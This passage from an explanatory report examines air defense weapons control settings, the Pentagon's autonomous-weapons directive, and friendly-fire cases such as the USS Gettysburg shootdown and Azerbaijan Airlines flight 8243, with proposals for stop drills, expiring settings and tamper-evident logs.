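A weapons control status also affects whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, for example, but not a general class or type of target. A weapons free order for low-flying drones covers a class, so it does not count as selecting a target. A launcher that fires based on that order alone is an autonomous weapon, even though a commander gave the order.

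Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Much of air defense is exempt. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target equipment. It also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so the policy already allows for automatic fire to save a machine. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

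### Whether the definitions still fit

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, said "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited, though no definition is universally accepted.

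On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and operational authorities, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). For weapons control status, that would mean writing rules into software for who may change a setting and whose order takes precedence. The deadline fell on 3 September, and a revision could alter any of the 2023 provisions.

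CSIS thinks the update will matter only if it changes the definition. It argues that people apply the current definition to the drone or missile that strikes the target, while the decision is increasingly made by software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. The definition CSIS proposes would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one.

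Suppose an air defense network picks a target and orders a distant launcher to fire, with no person involved. Reviewers who examine the two separately would see a network that sends messages and a launcher that obeys orders, and could miss that together they form an autonomous weapon. The directive may already cover the pair, because it says that an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and here software selects them. CSIS accepts that the definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Its complaint is largely about how people read the definition, and a sentence of guidance might fix that as well as a new definition would.

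CSIS would also apply the directive to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. A broad reading of that category includes software that only labels tracks. The Tornado case supports including such software, since the label contributed more to the crew's deaths than the launch control did. But a wider category means more software to review, and senior officials have limited time to examine each program. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions over replacing them, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes different definitions for different purposes.

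Hepworth and colleagues want to change the standard for people instead. They regard "meaningful human control" as too close to micromanagement and propose "meaningful human command", in which commanders state their intent and set limits, and machines act within them. Weapons control status already works roughly this way. The approach comes from armies in which commanders trust subordinates to understand the purpose of an order. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant at weapons free who sees an airliner understands that the commander did not mean airliners, but software needs that exception written into its instructions.

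A growing number of countries and private organizations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's expert group on these weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments may find the new phrase easier to accept because it lets them define the context. An air defense programmer would still need to know how certain an identification must be, how long an order lasts and what a launcher should do when its link fails.

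## Turning the settings back

An outdated order can do as much harm as one that was wrong from the start. To undo a step toward readiness, a commander may have to change the setting back, stop any engagement under way, and reset the crew's expectations. A message can return a battery from weapons free to weapons tight in seconds, but it does not recall a missile already launched. It also does little to make an operator who has spent an hour shooting at cruise missiles expect the next fast track to be friendly.

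Old assumptions can also remain in software. A battery may have already labeled its tracks with wartime point values when an officer selects the peacetime values. The change then protects aircraft already on the screen only if the program relabels them.

### Orders that stop a shot

The U.S. Army has three orders for stopping an engagement, and they differ most in what happens to missiles already in the air.

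| Order | Before launch | Missiles in flight | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stops firing | The unit must keep them from intercepting, if it can | Emergency protection of friendly or neutral aircraft |
| Cease fire | Stops the firing sequence against one target; the unit may keep tracking it | Continue to the target | Keeping two units from shooting at the same target |
| Engage hold | Blocks automatic engagement of one target (Patriot and THAAD only) | Continue to the target | Preventing a redundant engagement while one is under way |

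An officer who wants to stop a missile closing on a friendly aircraft needs to order "hold fire". "Cease fire" allows the missile to continue, although in everyday English it sounds like the strongest of these orders. Not every type of unit can use every order.

Engage hold is a weak safeguard for friendly aircraft because its main purpose is to avoid wasting missiles. The definition covers only automatic engagement, so it does not forbid an operator from firing at the same target by hand. The order also applies to a specified target, so it may not carry over if the radar loses the aircraft and then picks it up again as a new track.

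None of the three orders changes the weapons control status. Suppose ten friendly aircraft with failed transponders are approaching a battery at weapons free. If an officer orders "cease fire" against one of them, the battery may still fire at the other nine. At 15 seconds per order, protecting all ten would take two and a half minutes. A single change to weapons tight would protect every aircraft not labeled hostile, but it might not stop a missile already in flight, so the officer may need to give both orders.

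Stopping a missile in flight can also be a mistake, since it wastes the shot if the target is a real warhead. In June 2017, the United States tested the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that Navy ships fire at ballistic missiles. A sailor wrongly marked the target as friendly, which triggered the interceptor's self-destruct function, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*.

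### Why going back takes longer

A crew that sees a missile coming can raise its own readiness at once. To reverse the change, someone must decide the danger has passed and send an order, and the crew must receive and believe it. A failure at any of these points leaves the higher setting in place.

Commanders are slow to turn the settings back partly because the end of an attack is harder to confirm than its start. One confirmed missile shows that an attack has begun, but a quiet sky may only mean that the next wave has not arrived. In a hypothetical example, attackers send waves at random, on average one every 20 minutes, and a commander is initially 90 percent sure that the attack is still going on. Each quiet minute lowers that probability only slightly.

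| Quiet time | Chance that the attack is still going on |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 31% |
| 88 minutes | 10% |

The commander can therefore raise the setting after one sighting but needs 88 minutes of quiet to be 90 percent sure that it is safe to lower it. That caution is reasonable, but during that time friendly aircraft returning from the fight have to fly past crews that still expect an attack.

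The process is slower still because only headquarters can lower the warning it has set. Sector commanders must wait for the order even when they know their own sky is clear, and a unit that has lost contact cannot receive it at all.

Operators can switch from automatic back to semi-automatic in a moment, but they then have to learn which tracks the system has already engaged, which it was about to engage, and which labels look doubtful. Bertuccelli estimates that a Patriot officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a single launch, so one officer would need between 2 and 12 minutes to review 12 tracks. Hawley's doubts about how proficient crews become suggest that many would be near the slower end. During the review, the system fires at nothing without approval, which gives a commander under attack a reason to delay the change.

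### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defense in a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December local time (just before midnight GMT on 21 December), the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. All four aviators survived. A year later the Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times describes in detail.

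The cruiser and the carrier had spent little time working together. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A shortage of refueling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that one official in the group told investigators the shortened exercise left no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The cruiser's crew also did not help plan that night's strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area. Many of those on watch did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

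The ship's systems for identifying friendly aircraft were unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several intermittent IFF faults. The display sometimes showed stale information or left out Mode 5 replies, the encrypted signals that should have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. It failed for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shots.

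Several other sources of information weakened at about the same time. The cruiser reduced its main radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the group's airborne early-warning plane was malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two more friendly aircraft appeared as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

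The crew therefore still had expectations that the evidence no longer supported. The cruiser had been fighting off missiles and drones shortly before, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether that threat had ended. Nobody told the new watch that the ship's own equipment might be the reason an aircraft was silent.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:25 GMT | The Gettysburg fires at the first Super Hornet |
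| 92 seconds later | It fires at the second |
| Afterward | It targets a third friendly jet, and someone aboard shouts "abort" |
| Almost 23:30 GMT | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice something wrong, seeing friendly tracks at 23:25 where others had identified a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain, the officer running the air and sea picture for the admiral, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. Other people called for a cease-fire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

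The 92-second interval and the "abort" come from WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). They and the five-minute delay show how little the formal chain of command contributed. An order within about a minute of the first launch could have prevented the second. No more aircraft were lost during the rest of the delay, but only because someone close to the weapons shouted, without needing to persuade a headquarters or get through on a crowded radio circuit.

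It is unclear whether anyone also stopped the second missile in flight. The news agency AP reported that the cruiser stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out, felt their aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them, and watched it explode in the water. These accounts could both be true if the cruiser stopped guiding the missile and it flew on. If so, someone on the cruiser did what "hold fire" requires before the strike group's battle watch captain had ordered anything.

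Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at another American aircraft, an MQ-9 drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles failed to reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They did not accept the faults as an excuse, because people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. The admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. In its public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

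### Was the warning red?

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered an explanation months before the release. Relying on unnamed sources, he wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an "Air Warning Red" was in force that night and that the ships were tasked with killing anything "not positively identified as friendly". That phrase matches the definition of weapons free.

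The Navy's summary and the press accounts of its report don't confirm either the red warning or the weapons free status. The released text may omit them. The report is the most heavily redacted of four that the Navy published together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). A red warning is plausible, since Houthi missiles and drones had attacked the group that night.

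It is harder to infer that the crew was at weapons free. The jets appeared as "unknown", which would have made them permitted targets under that status. But the crew believed they were enemy missiles, and a crew at weapons tight may also fire at a track it has identified as hostile, so the shots are consistent with either status. Eyer also writes as if the red warning automatically loosened the firing rule, whereas in doctrine a commander has to order the warning and the weapons status separately.

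The investigation supports other parts of Eyer's account, including the faults in IFF and in the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16. Eyer had also asked why neither the admiral nor the battle watch captain intervened. Strike groups use "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless the commander objects. This resembles decentralized control, and under it the cruiser had permission to continue as long as the staff stayed silent.

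The investigators' findings contradict Eyer's claim that the engagement was "inevitable" once the faults had combined, and details in his own account support the investigators. He wrote that one operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar picture. Another recognized the jet's radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was a friend, but not forcefully enough to be heard. If Eyer's sources are right, three people had the evidence needed to stop the shot, and none of them got it to the captain in a form he acted on.

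### What five minutes costs

On the Gettysburg, people decided each shot, so the ship could fire only as fast as its crew could find and engage targets. Automated units would keep firing at their own pace while a headquarters worked out what had gone wrong.

In a hypothetical force of 50 automated units under a setting that has become too loose, each unit makes an average of 0.01 wrong engagements a minute, or one every 100 minutes. An observer watching a single unit might not notice a problem for an hour, but together the units make 0.5 wrong engagements a minute. They make an average of 2.5 if the order to stop takes five minutes to reach them, and 0.25 if it takes 30 seconds. Assuming the errors are independent, the shorter delay reduces the chance of at least one wrong engagement from about 92 percent to 22 percent.

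A few units that miss an order can matter more than how quickly the rest receive it. If an order reaches 45 units in 30 seconds but five remain out of contact for an hour under the loose setting, the 45 make an average of 0.225 wrong engagements in total and the five make an average of 3. The combined average of about 3.2 is higher than the 2.5 expected if all 50 had received the order after five minutes. A headquarters that measures only how quickly most of its units respond would miss the errors made by the five.

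Errors may also come in clusters. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF software problem on the Gettysburg was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. If 50 units share a fault, an average of 2.5 wrong engagements a night could mean none on nine nights out of ten and 25 on the tenth. Most of those 25 might happen before anyone recognized the pattern.

A stop also halts fire at real attackers. Suppose the same 50 units together also shoot down one real attacker a minute. A five-minute stop would then prevent 2.5 wrong engagements but let five attackers through. A narrower order, such as one that stops fire at airplanes but not at ballistic missiles, could still prevent most of the wrong engagements while letting fewer attackers through, if the software tells the two apart correctly.

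A short pause may be justified even when the officer is far from sure that friends are in danger. Suppose attackers arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes, and a ship has only a brief moment to shoot each one down. A 30-second pause then has about a 5 percent chance of letting an attacker through. If that would be as harmful as shooting down a friendly jet, the pause is worthwhile when it has more than a 5 percent chance of saving a jet. If a missile hit on a ship would be ten times as bad, that chance must be more than about 50 percent. A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" from a genuine pilot would probably justify the pause in either case.

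### Settings that expire

A commander can give each loosened setting an end time so that tightening it again doesn't depend on a stop order. In an automated force, for example, weapons free could revert to weapons tight unless headquarters renewed it.

If a setting becomes wrong at a random moment in its term, it stays in force for another half a term on average before it lapses. The table applies this average to the 50 units, assuming nobody sends a stop order and headquarters does not renew the wrong setting.

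| Term | Average time the wrong setting lasts | Wrong engagements by 50 units | Renewals the units need per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.25 | 3,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.25 | 600 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 | 300 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 | 100 |

If settings were turned back only by expiring, they would have to expire after one minute to match a stop order that arrives in 30 seconds. That would require 3,000 renewals an hour, or 60 broadcasts an hour if one message could serve every unit. Heavy message traffic may also be dangerous, since the Canadian team thought overload was the most likely reason for any failed call before the loss of flight 752.

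Short terms also make jamming more effective. If an enemy blocks all messages for two minutes, every unit on a one-minute term lapses to tight during the attack. With ten-minute terms and evenly spaced renewals, only about ten of the 50 do. But longer terms also leave mistakes in place for longer.

If headquarters let software send the renewals, it would lose most of the benefit of expiry, because the setting would again continue until a person stopped it. Expiry works as a human check only if someone considers at each renewal whether the reason for the setting still holds. A person can do that every half hour but probably not every minute.

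A ship could also return to tight automatically whenever its IFF equipment failed, or whenever a new watch took over, until the new officers had reviewed the faults and approved the looser setting again. On the Gettysburg, the reset at the change of watch would have forced a useful conversation about the faults, though it would have taken some of the officers' attention during a dangerous night. The reset for IFF failures might have worked poorly because the ship's faults came and went. The status could have changed repeatedly, and a crew under attack might well have switched the feature off.

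A return to weapons tight would not by itself have protected the Super Hornets, because the crew believed the jets were missiles. Having the system switch itself back from automatic to semi-automatic fire would not always help either. If that happened in the middle of a raid, operators would suddenly have to approve every shot without having followed the engagements so far. A countdown on the display would give them time to prepare or ask for an extension, but they would have to divide their attention while it ran.

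### Rehearsing the stop

The Navy already had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders recognized what was happening on 21 December, it was too late to save the first jet. A crew that has practiced engagements but never practiced stopping one has to work out, during a real engagement, who may stop it, on which circuit, and in what words.

A useful drill would begin with an ambiguous report, such as a pilot's call or a friendly symbol in the wrong place, and measure the time until the last unit stopped firing. It would include a unit that has lost its radio and an operator who doubts the order. Crews would also need to practice resuming fire, because an enemy who has heard the drill could imitate the stop call. Requiring a code would make imitation harder but add seconds, and a pilot under fire may not have the code at hand.

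Such drills take days at sea with the whole group, and the strike group's exercise had shrunk from ten days to two. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa when he signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame for sending the group into combat with faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk, and that a better assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw.

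## Knowing which setting is in force

People can question a setting only if they know what it is. On the USS Stark in 1987, the captain and his watch disagreed about the ship's readiness condition. In 2003, a tactical director ordered Patriot launchers to ready status without realizing, or remembering, that the batteries were on automatic. Psychologists call this mode confusion, a false belief about which mode an automated system is in.

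### At the console

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from airline cockpits, where the same entry can mean different things in different modes. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One explanation investigators considered was that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as intended.

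Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots lose track of such modes. In an experiment published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulator through a scenario designed to test their knowledge of the flight computer. They handled routine tasks well but had more trouble in unusual situations with little time, often because they did not know which mode was active or what it would do next. In a 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods pointed out that newer automation could also change modes without a direct command from the pilot, for example on reaching a set altitude. A pilot could then make a mistake by not noticing the change, without having pressed a wrong button.

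In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour. The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that their selections had taken effect, and often missed changes the automation made by itself.

Patriot's mode can change in a similar way, because it depends on the type of target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army began requiring manual engagement of aircraft and cruise missiles after the 2003 shootdowns, but crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. If the software reclassifies an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado, engaging it may no longer require a person's approval. The mode switch stays in the same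 position, so an operator can't detect the change by checking it.

Knowing the mode therefore takes more than reading a label. Hawley and colleagues use a three-part definition of situational awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director needed all three to foresee that a launcher would fire once it was ready.

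Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, also separates systems by when they tell the operator what they have done. At level 7 the computer acts and must then inform the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. A designer could apply the same levels to changes of setting. If headquarters can loosen a battery's status over a data link, the crew needs at least the reporting that level 7 requires, because people rarely ask about a change they do not suspect.

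Better signals can help people notice mode changes. Two simulator studies, by Aaron Sklar and Sarter in 1999 and by Mark Nikolic and Sarter in 2001, compared the usual small mode indicator with vibrations on the skin and with displays visible at the edge of vision. Both alternatives helped pilots detect more of the unexpected mode changes and respond faster, and neither disrupted their other visual tasks more than the usual indicator did. Speed matters in air defense too. If an operator checked the mode display every three minutes, they would notice a change a minute and a half late on average, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide.

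Alarms work less well when there are many of them, so a designer might reserve vibration for changes that remove the need for a person's approval. The display could also state the combined effect of the settings, such as "Will fire at unknown aircraft without approval." This is harder to misread than separate indicators for weapons free and automatic, which two officers may have set an hour apart. A display could meet the interface requirements in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without stating the combined effect.

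### Broadcasting and acknowledging a status

The U.S. Army distinguishes positive control, which uses orders for particular engagements, from procedural control, which relies on rules everyone has received beforehand. Weapons control status and air defense warnings are procedural. Patriot crews typically also need an order before they engage an aircraft, which gives headquarters a chance to notice that a battery has the wrong status. Avenger crews more often start engagements themselves under procedural control, so an outdated status may go unnoticed until a crew fires.

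Headquarters can send a change of setting by voice or data link, but an acknowledgment doesn't necessarily mean the change has taken effect. On the radio, "roger" means only that the listener received the message, while "wilco" means the listener will comply. A data link can confirm automatically that a message reached the battery's computer, even if nobody in the battery has read it. The most useful reply would be a report from the launcher showing which setting is actually in force.

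The Army requires a report for at least one of its fire control orders. A unit given the order "cover" must get ready to engage a target and report that it is tracking the target and ready to fire. The definition of weapons control status does not require a report, although a unit's own procedures may.

Suppose headquarters orders 50 batteries to change from free to tight, and each has a hypothetical 2 percent chance of missing the message. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 receive it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If headquarters repeats the order once to every battery that has not acknowledged it, the chance rises to about 98 percent.

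Acknowledgments can also get lost. If 2 percent of them do, about two of the 50 batteries will be silent after the first message. On average, one will have missed the order and the other will have changed its status but had its reply lost, and headquarters cannot tell which is which.

More replies reduce the doubt but cannot remove it. A battery that acknowledges an order does not know whether its acknowledgment arrived. Headquarters can confirm that it did, but then headquarters does not know whether the confirmation arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. If any message can get lost, no finite exchange makes both sides certain that they agree.

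Headquarters can still act safely by assuming the more dangerous setting. When it orders a tighter status, it can treat each battery as still at weapons free until that battery reports the change. When it orders weapons free, it can assume every battery has changed as soon as it sends the order, and keep friendly aircraft away from then on.

Two neighboring batteries can also have different settings even when every message arrives. They may be in different sectors, or an order may expire for one and remain in force for the other. If they share a data link, both crews may see the same aircraft labeled "unknown" and assume they would treat it the same way. The first battery, at weapons tight, lets it pass. The pilot then flies into the area of the second, which is at weapons free and is allowed to fire.

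### What friendly pilots know

American pilots learn about defended airspace mainly through documents. According to the U.S. Army, an airspace control plan gives general procedures, and an airspace control order coordinates the needs of everyone using the airspace. Crews study both documents and any special instructions for the mission before takeoff, and controllers radio later changes to them.

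A weapons status can change faster than news of the change can spread. In another hypothetical example, a defended zone is 60 kilometers across, a jet flies at 250 meters per second, and a warning takes five minutes to reach every pilot. A jet that has just entered the zone when its pilot hears the warning needs up to four more minutes to cross it. A commander who wants the zone clear before declaring weapons free must therefore send the warning nine minutes ahead. Giving that much notice is easy when the change is planned but may be impossible during a surprise attack.

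Pilots may not need to know the status if they know which route, height and time will keep them safe. The Tornado's crew was following the published return procedure. Knowing the status would help pilots who know their transponder is broken, because they might risk crossing a zone at weapons tight but should avoid one at weapons free. It would not have helped the Tornado's crew, whose transponder probably failed without warning in the cockpit. Broadcasting the status could tell an enemy where defenses are most restricted.

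### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

Civilian crews depend even more on what the military chooses to tell them. On 25 December 2024, missile fragments crippled an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 near Grozny, in southern Russia. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea and crashed while trying to land at Aktau, in Kazakhstan. Thirty-eight of the 67 people aboard died.

Russia's air defenses were fighting Ukrainian drones that morning. Three days later, President Vladimir Putin said they had been repelling attacks on Grozny, Mozdok and Vladikavkaz while the airliner was trying to land (Fortune, 2024). The most detailed public account of the flight is *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, the preliminary report that Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport published in February 2025.

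| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:26 | The crew reports that both GPS receivers have lost their signal |
| 04:53 | The crew abandons a first approach to Grozny |
| 05:09 | The tower clears the aircraft to land on its second approach |
| 05:11:42 | The crew says it is returning to Baku |
| 05:13:31 | The cockpit recorder picks up a bang, and the autopilot disconnects |
| 05:13:56 | It picks up a second bang |
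| 05:14:17 | The tower tells the crew to climb faster |
| 05:15 | The closure of the airspace around Grozny takes effect |
| 05:15:57 | The crew reports a bird strike and says that two seats have exploded |
| 06:27:58 | The aircraft hits the ground near Aktau |

Russia closes airspace in such an emergency with a signal called "Kover", or "Carpet". According to FlightGlobal, air defense authorities can use it to order all aircraft except those of the armed forces and rescue agencies to land at once or leave the zone. A coordinator in Rostov passed the signal to other control centers as "Carpet" at "15 minutes" with a radius of 50, presumably kilometers.

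One line in Orda's English translation, *AZAL Plane Crash*, reads "in 15 minutes", which would put the closure later. It more likely means 15 minutes past the hour, because the Grozny tower used the same style at 05:04, when it gave the weather "for the fourth minute". If so, the closure took effect 89 seconds after the first bang.

It is less clear when somebody decided on the closure. The published transcript gives no time for the coordinator's first calls. The coordinator already knew by then that the flight was returning to Baku, so the calls probably came after 05:11:42, but they could have come before or after the first bang. President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan said that Russia began the closure only after firing on the plane, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). The times are consistent with his account, but also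 with an order made a minute or two earlier that set 05:15 as its starting time. In that case, the battery fired before the airspace was due to be empty.

The radio exchanges in the preliminary report include no warning to the crew about drones, missiles or the closure, though the ministry printed only excerpts. The crew's one sign of trouble was the loss of GPS more than 40 minutes before the first bang, probably because of jamming meant to stop drones. But pilots near the war had become used to losing GPS, and the controllers responded by guiding the aircraft toward the airport. Aliyev said another Azerbaijan Airlines flight had received a warning ten days earlier, and asked why this crew had not.

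Nobody corrected the crew's belief about a bird strike either. Controllers passed it on to Makhachkala and then to Aktau, and one asked which engines the bird had hit. According to the recorders' timestamps, all three hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces, had lost pressure before the second bang, so stopping a second missile might not have saved the aircraft.

### What the governments have said since

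In December 2024 Putin apologized that the incident had happened in Russian airspace but did not say that Russia had caused it. In October 2025 he told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded beside the plane. Arab News' *Putin tells Azerbaijan’s Aliyev how Russian air defenses downed a passenger plane* (2025) called this his most candid admission to date. RFE/RL quotes him as saying that the missiles did not hit the plane directly but blew up a few meters away, "perhaps as a self-destruction measure".

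He also mentioned technical glitches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) replied that the missile involved, fired by a Pantsir-S1 system, is designed to explode near its target. A near miss is therefore not evidence that anyone tried to stop the missiles.

Kazakhstan's investigators have been more cautious. Their interim statement, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025), attributes the damage "presumably" to warhead fragments but says experts could not establish whose warhead it was.

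In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. Their *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's ministry, attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system". Azerbaijan also dropped its demand that those responsible be punished, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*.

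The joint statement's phrase "unintended operation" could describe a crew that mistook an airliner for a drone, a system that fired in automatic mode, or a launch that someone ordered by accident. The statement does not name the engagement mode, the rule for identifying targets or the person who approved the shots. In July 2025 an Azerbaijani news site published an anonymous letter, supposedly from the battery's commander, saying that he had fired on orders from the defense ministry despite thick fog and poor communications. The letter is unverified. If it is genuine, at least two people took part in the decision to fire, which "unintended operation" leaves out.

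### Guidance on flights over conflict zones

Each country decides whether to close its own airspace. In July 2014 Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 at 33,000 feet, killing 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board later concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely.

After that disaster, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, published guidance now known as Doc 10084. Under the guidance, governments should assess threats in their airspace, coordinate with their armed forces, and warn airlines or restrict flights where necessary. Airlines should make their own assessments and not assume that open airspace is safe. The definition of a conflict zone covers both areas of fighting and areas where forces are on heightened alert in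 a way that might endanger civil aircraft, so a raised alert state can be a reason to reconsider flights before anyone has fired.

Airlines seldom know the alert state, and a government that does know it may keep the airspace open anyway, as Iran did before the loss of flight 752. Kazakhstan's investigators formed a working group to check the actions of the Russian and Azerbaijani authorities and the airline against ICAO guidance, including how civil and military bodies worked together. In January 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency advised airlines to avoid Russian airspace west of 60 degrees east at all altitudes. Airlines can follow such advice without learning of each change of setting, but they also give up flights that would have been safe.

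### What an adversary can detect

An adversary can observe many of the physical signs of readiness and so partly infer a battery's alert state. Receivers can pick up a radar when it starts transmitting, and satellites or drones can photograph batteries leaving their bases and launchers raised to fire.

It is hard to verify from outside that a battery has stayed in semi-automatic mode as promised, or has returned to it as reported. Switching to automatic mode or changing who may approve a shot may involve only a computer setting or an order. Neither change moves a launcher or necessarily affects what the battery's radar transmits. An adversary might guess the mode by sending a drone and timing the response, but a well-drilled crew can fire quickly and an automatic system can delay its shot.

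### A record of the settings

Flight 8243's recorders produced a useful record. It shows that in the last second before the first bang, the autopilot was engaged and turning the aircraft toward a heading of 360 degrees, while the actual heading was 325. No government has published a comparable record for the launcher.

A record of an air defense system's settings would need several kinds of entry for investigators to establish who changed what, and when.

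| Entry | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The old and new setting, with the weapons, targets and airspace it covers | Whether a track was a permitted target |
| The person or software that made the change, and on whose authority | Whether a delegate exceeded the authority given |
| When headquarters sent the order, and when each unit received and applied it | Whether two units were acting under different settings |
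| The setting in force at the launcher when it fired | Whether a person had to approve the shot |
| The track's label, the evidence for it, and what the operator's display showed | Whether the operator could have noticed the error |
| The software version and identification criteria | Whether the same fault exists in other units |

The 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 shows why the fourth entry matters. In Hawley's account, a launcher fired automatically. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The remedy is a way to block automatic fire if Hawley is right, or better training or better information if the report is right. A time-stamped record of the mode and every button press would show which account is correct.

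The clocks also have to agree. For most of flight 8243, the flight data recorder ran 4 minutes and 32 seconds fast. Uncorrected, its data would have placed the damage at about 05:18, three minutes after the airspace closed instead of a minute and a half before. An investigator could have concluded that the airliner was flying through a closed zone when the missiles exploded.

Storage is a minor obstacle. If 100 units each change settings 50 times a day and each entry takes a kilobyte (again, invented figures), the entries total 5 megabytes a day. Recording tracks and displays would take far more space, but ships and aircraft already record such data. Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a complete record would reveal how a force identifies targets and when it lets its weapons fire automatically.

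A partial solution is to keep the record secret but let inspectors check later that nobody has altered it. Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. The force gives an outside body the latest fingerprint each day. After an accident, investigators can recalculate the fingerprints from the record and compare them with the ones the outside body holds. This method cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written or an event that nobody recorded.

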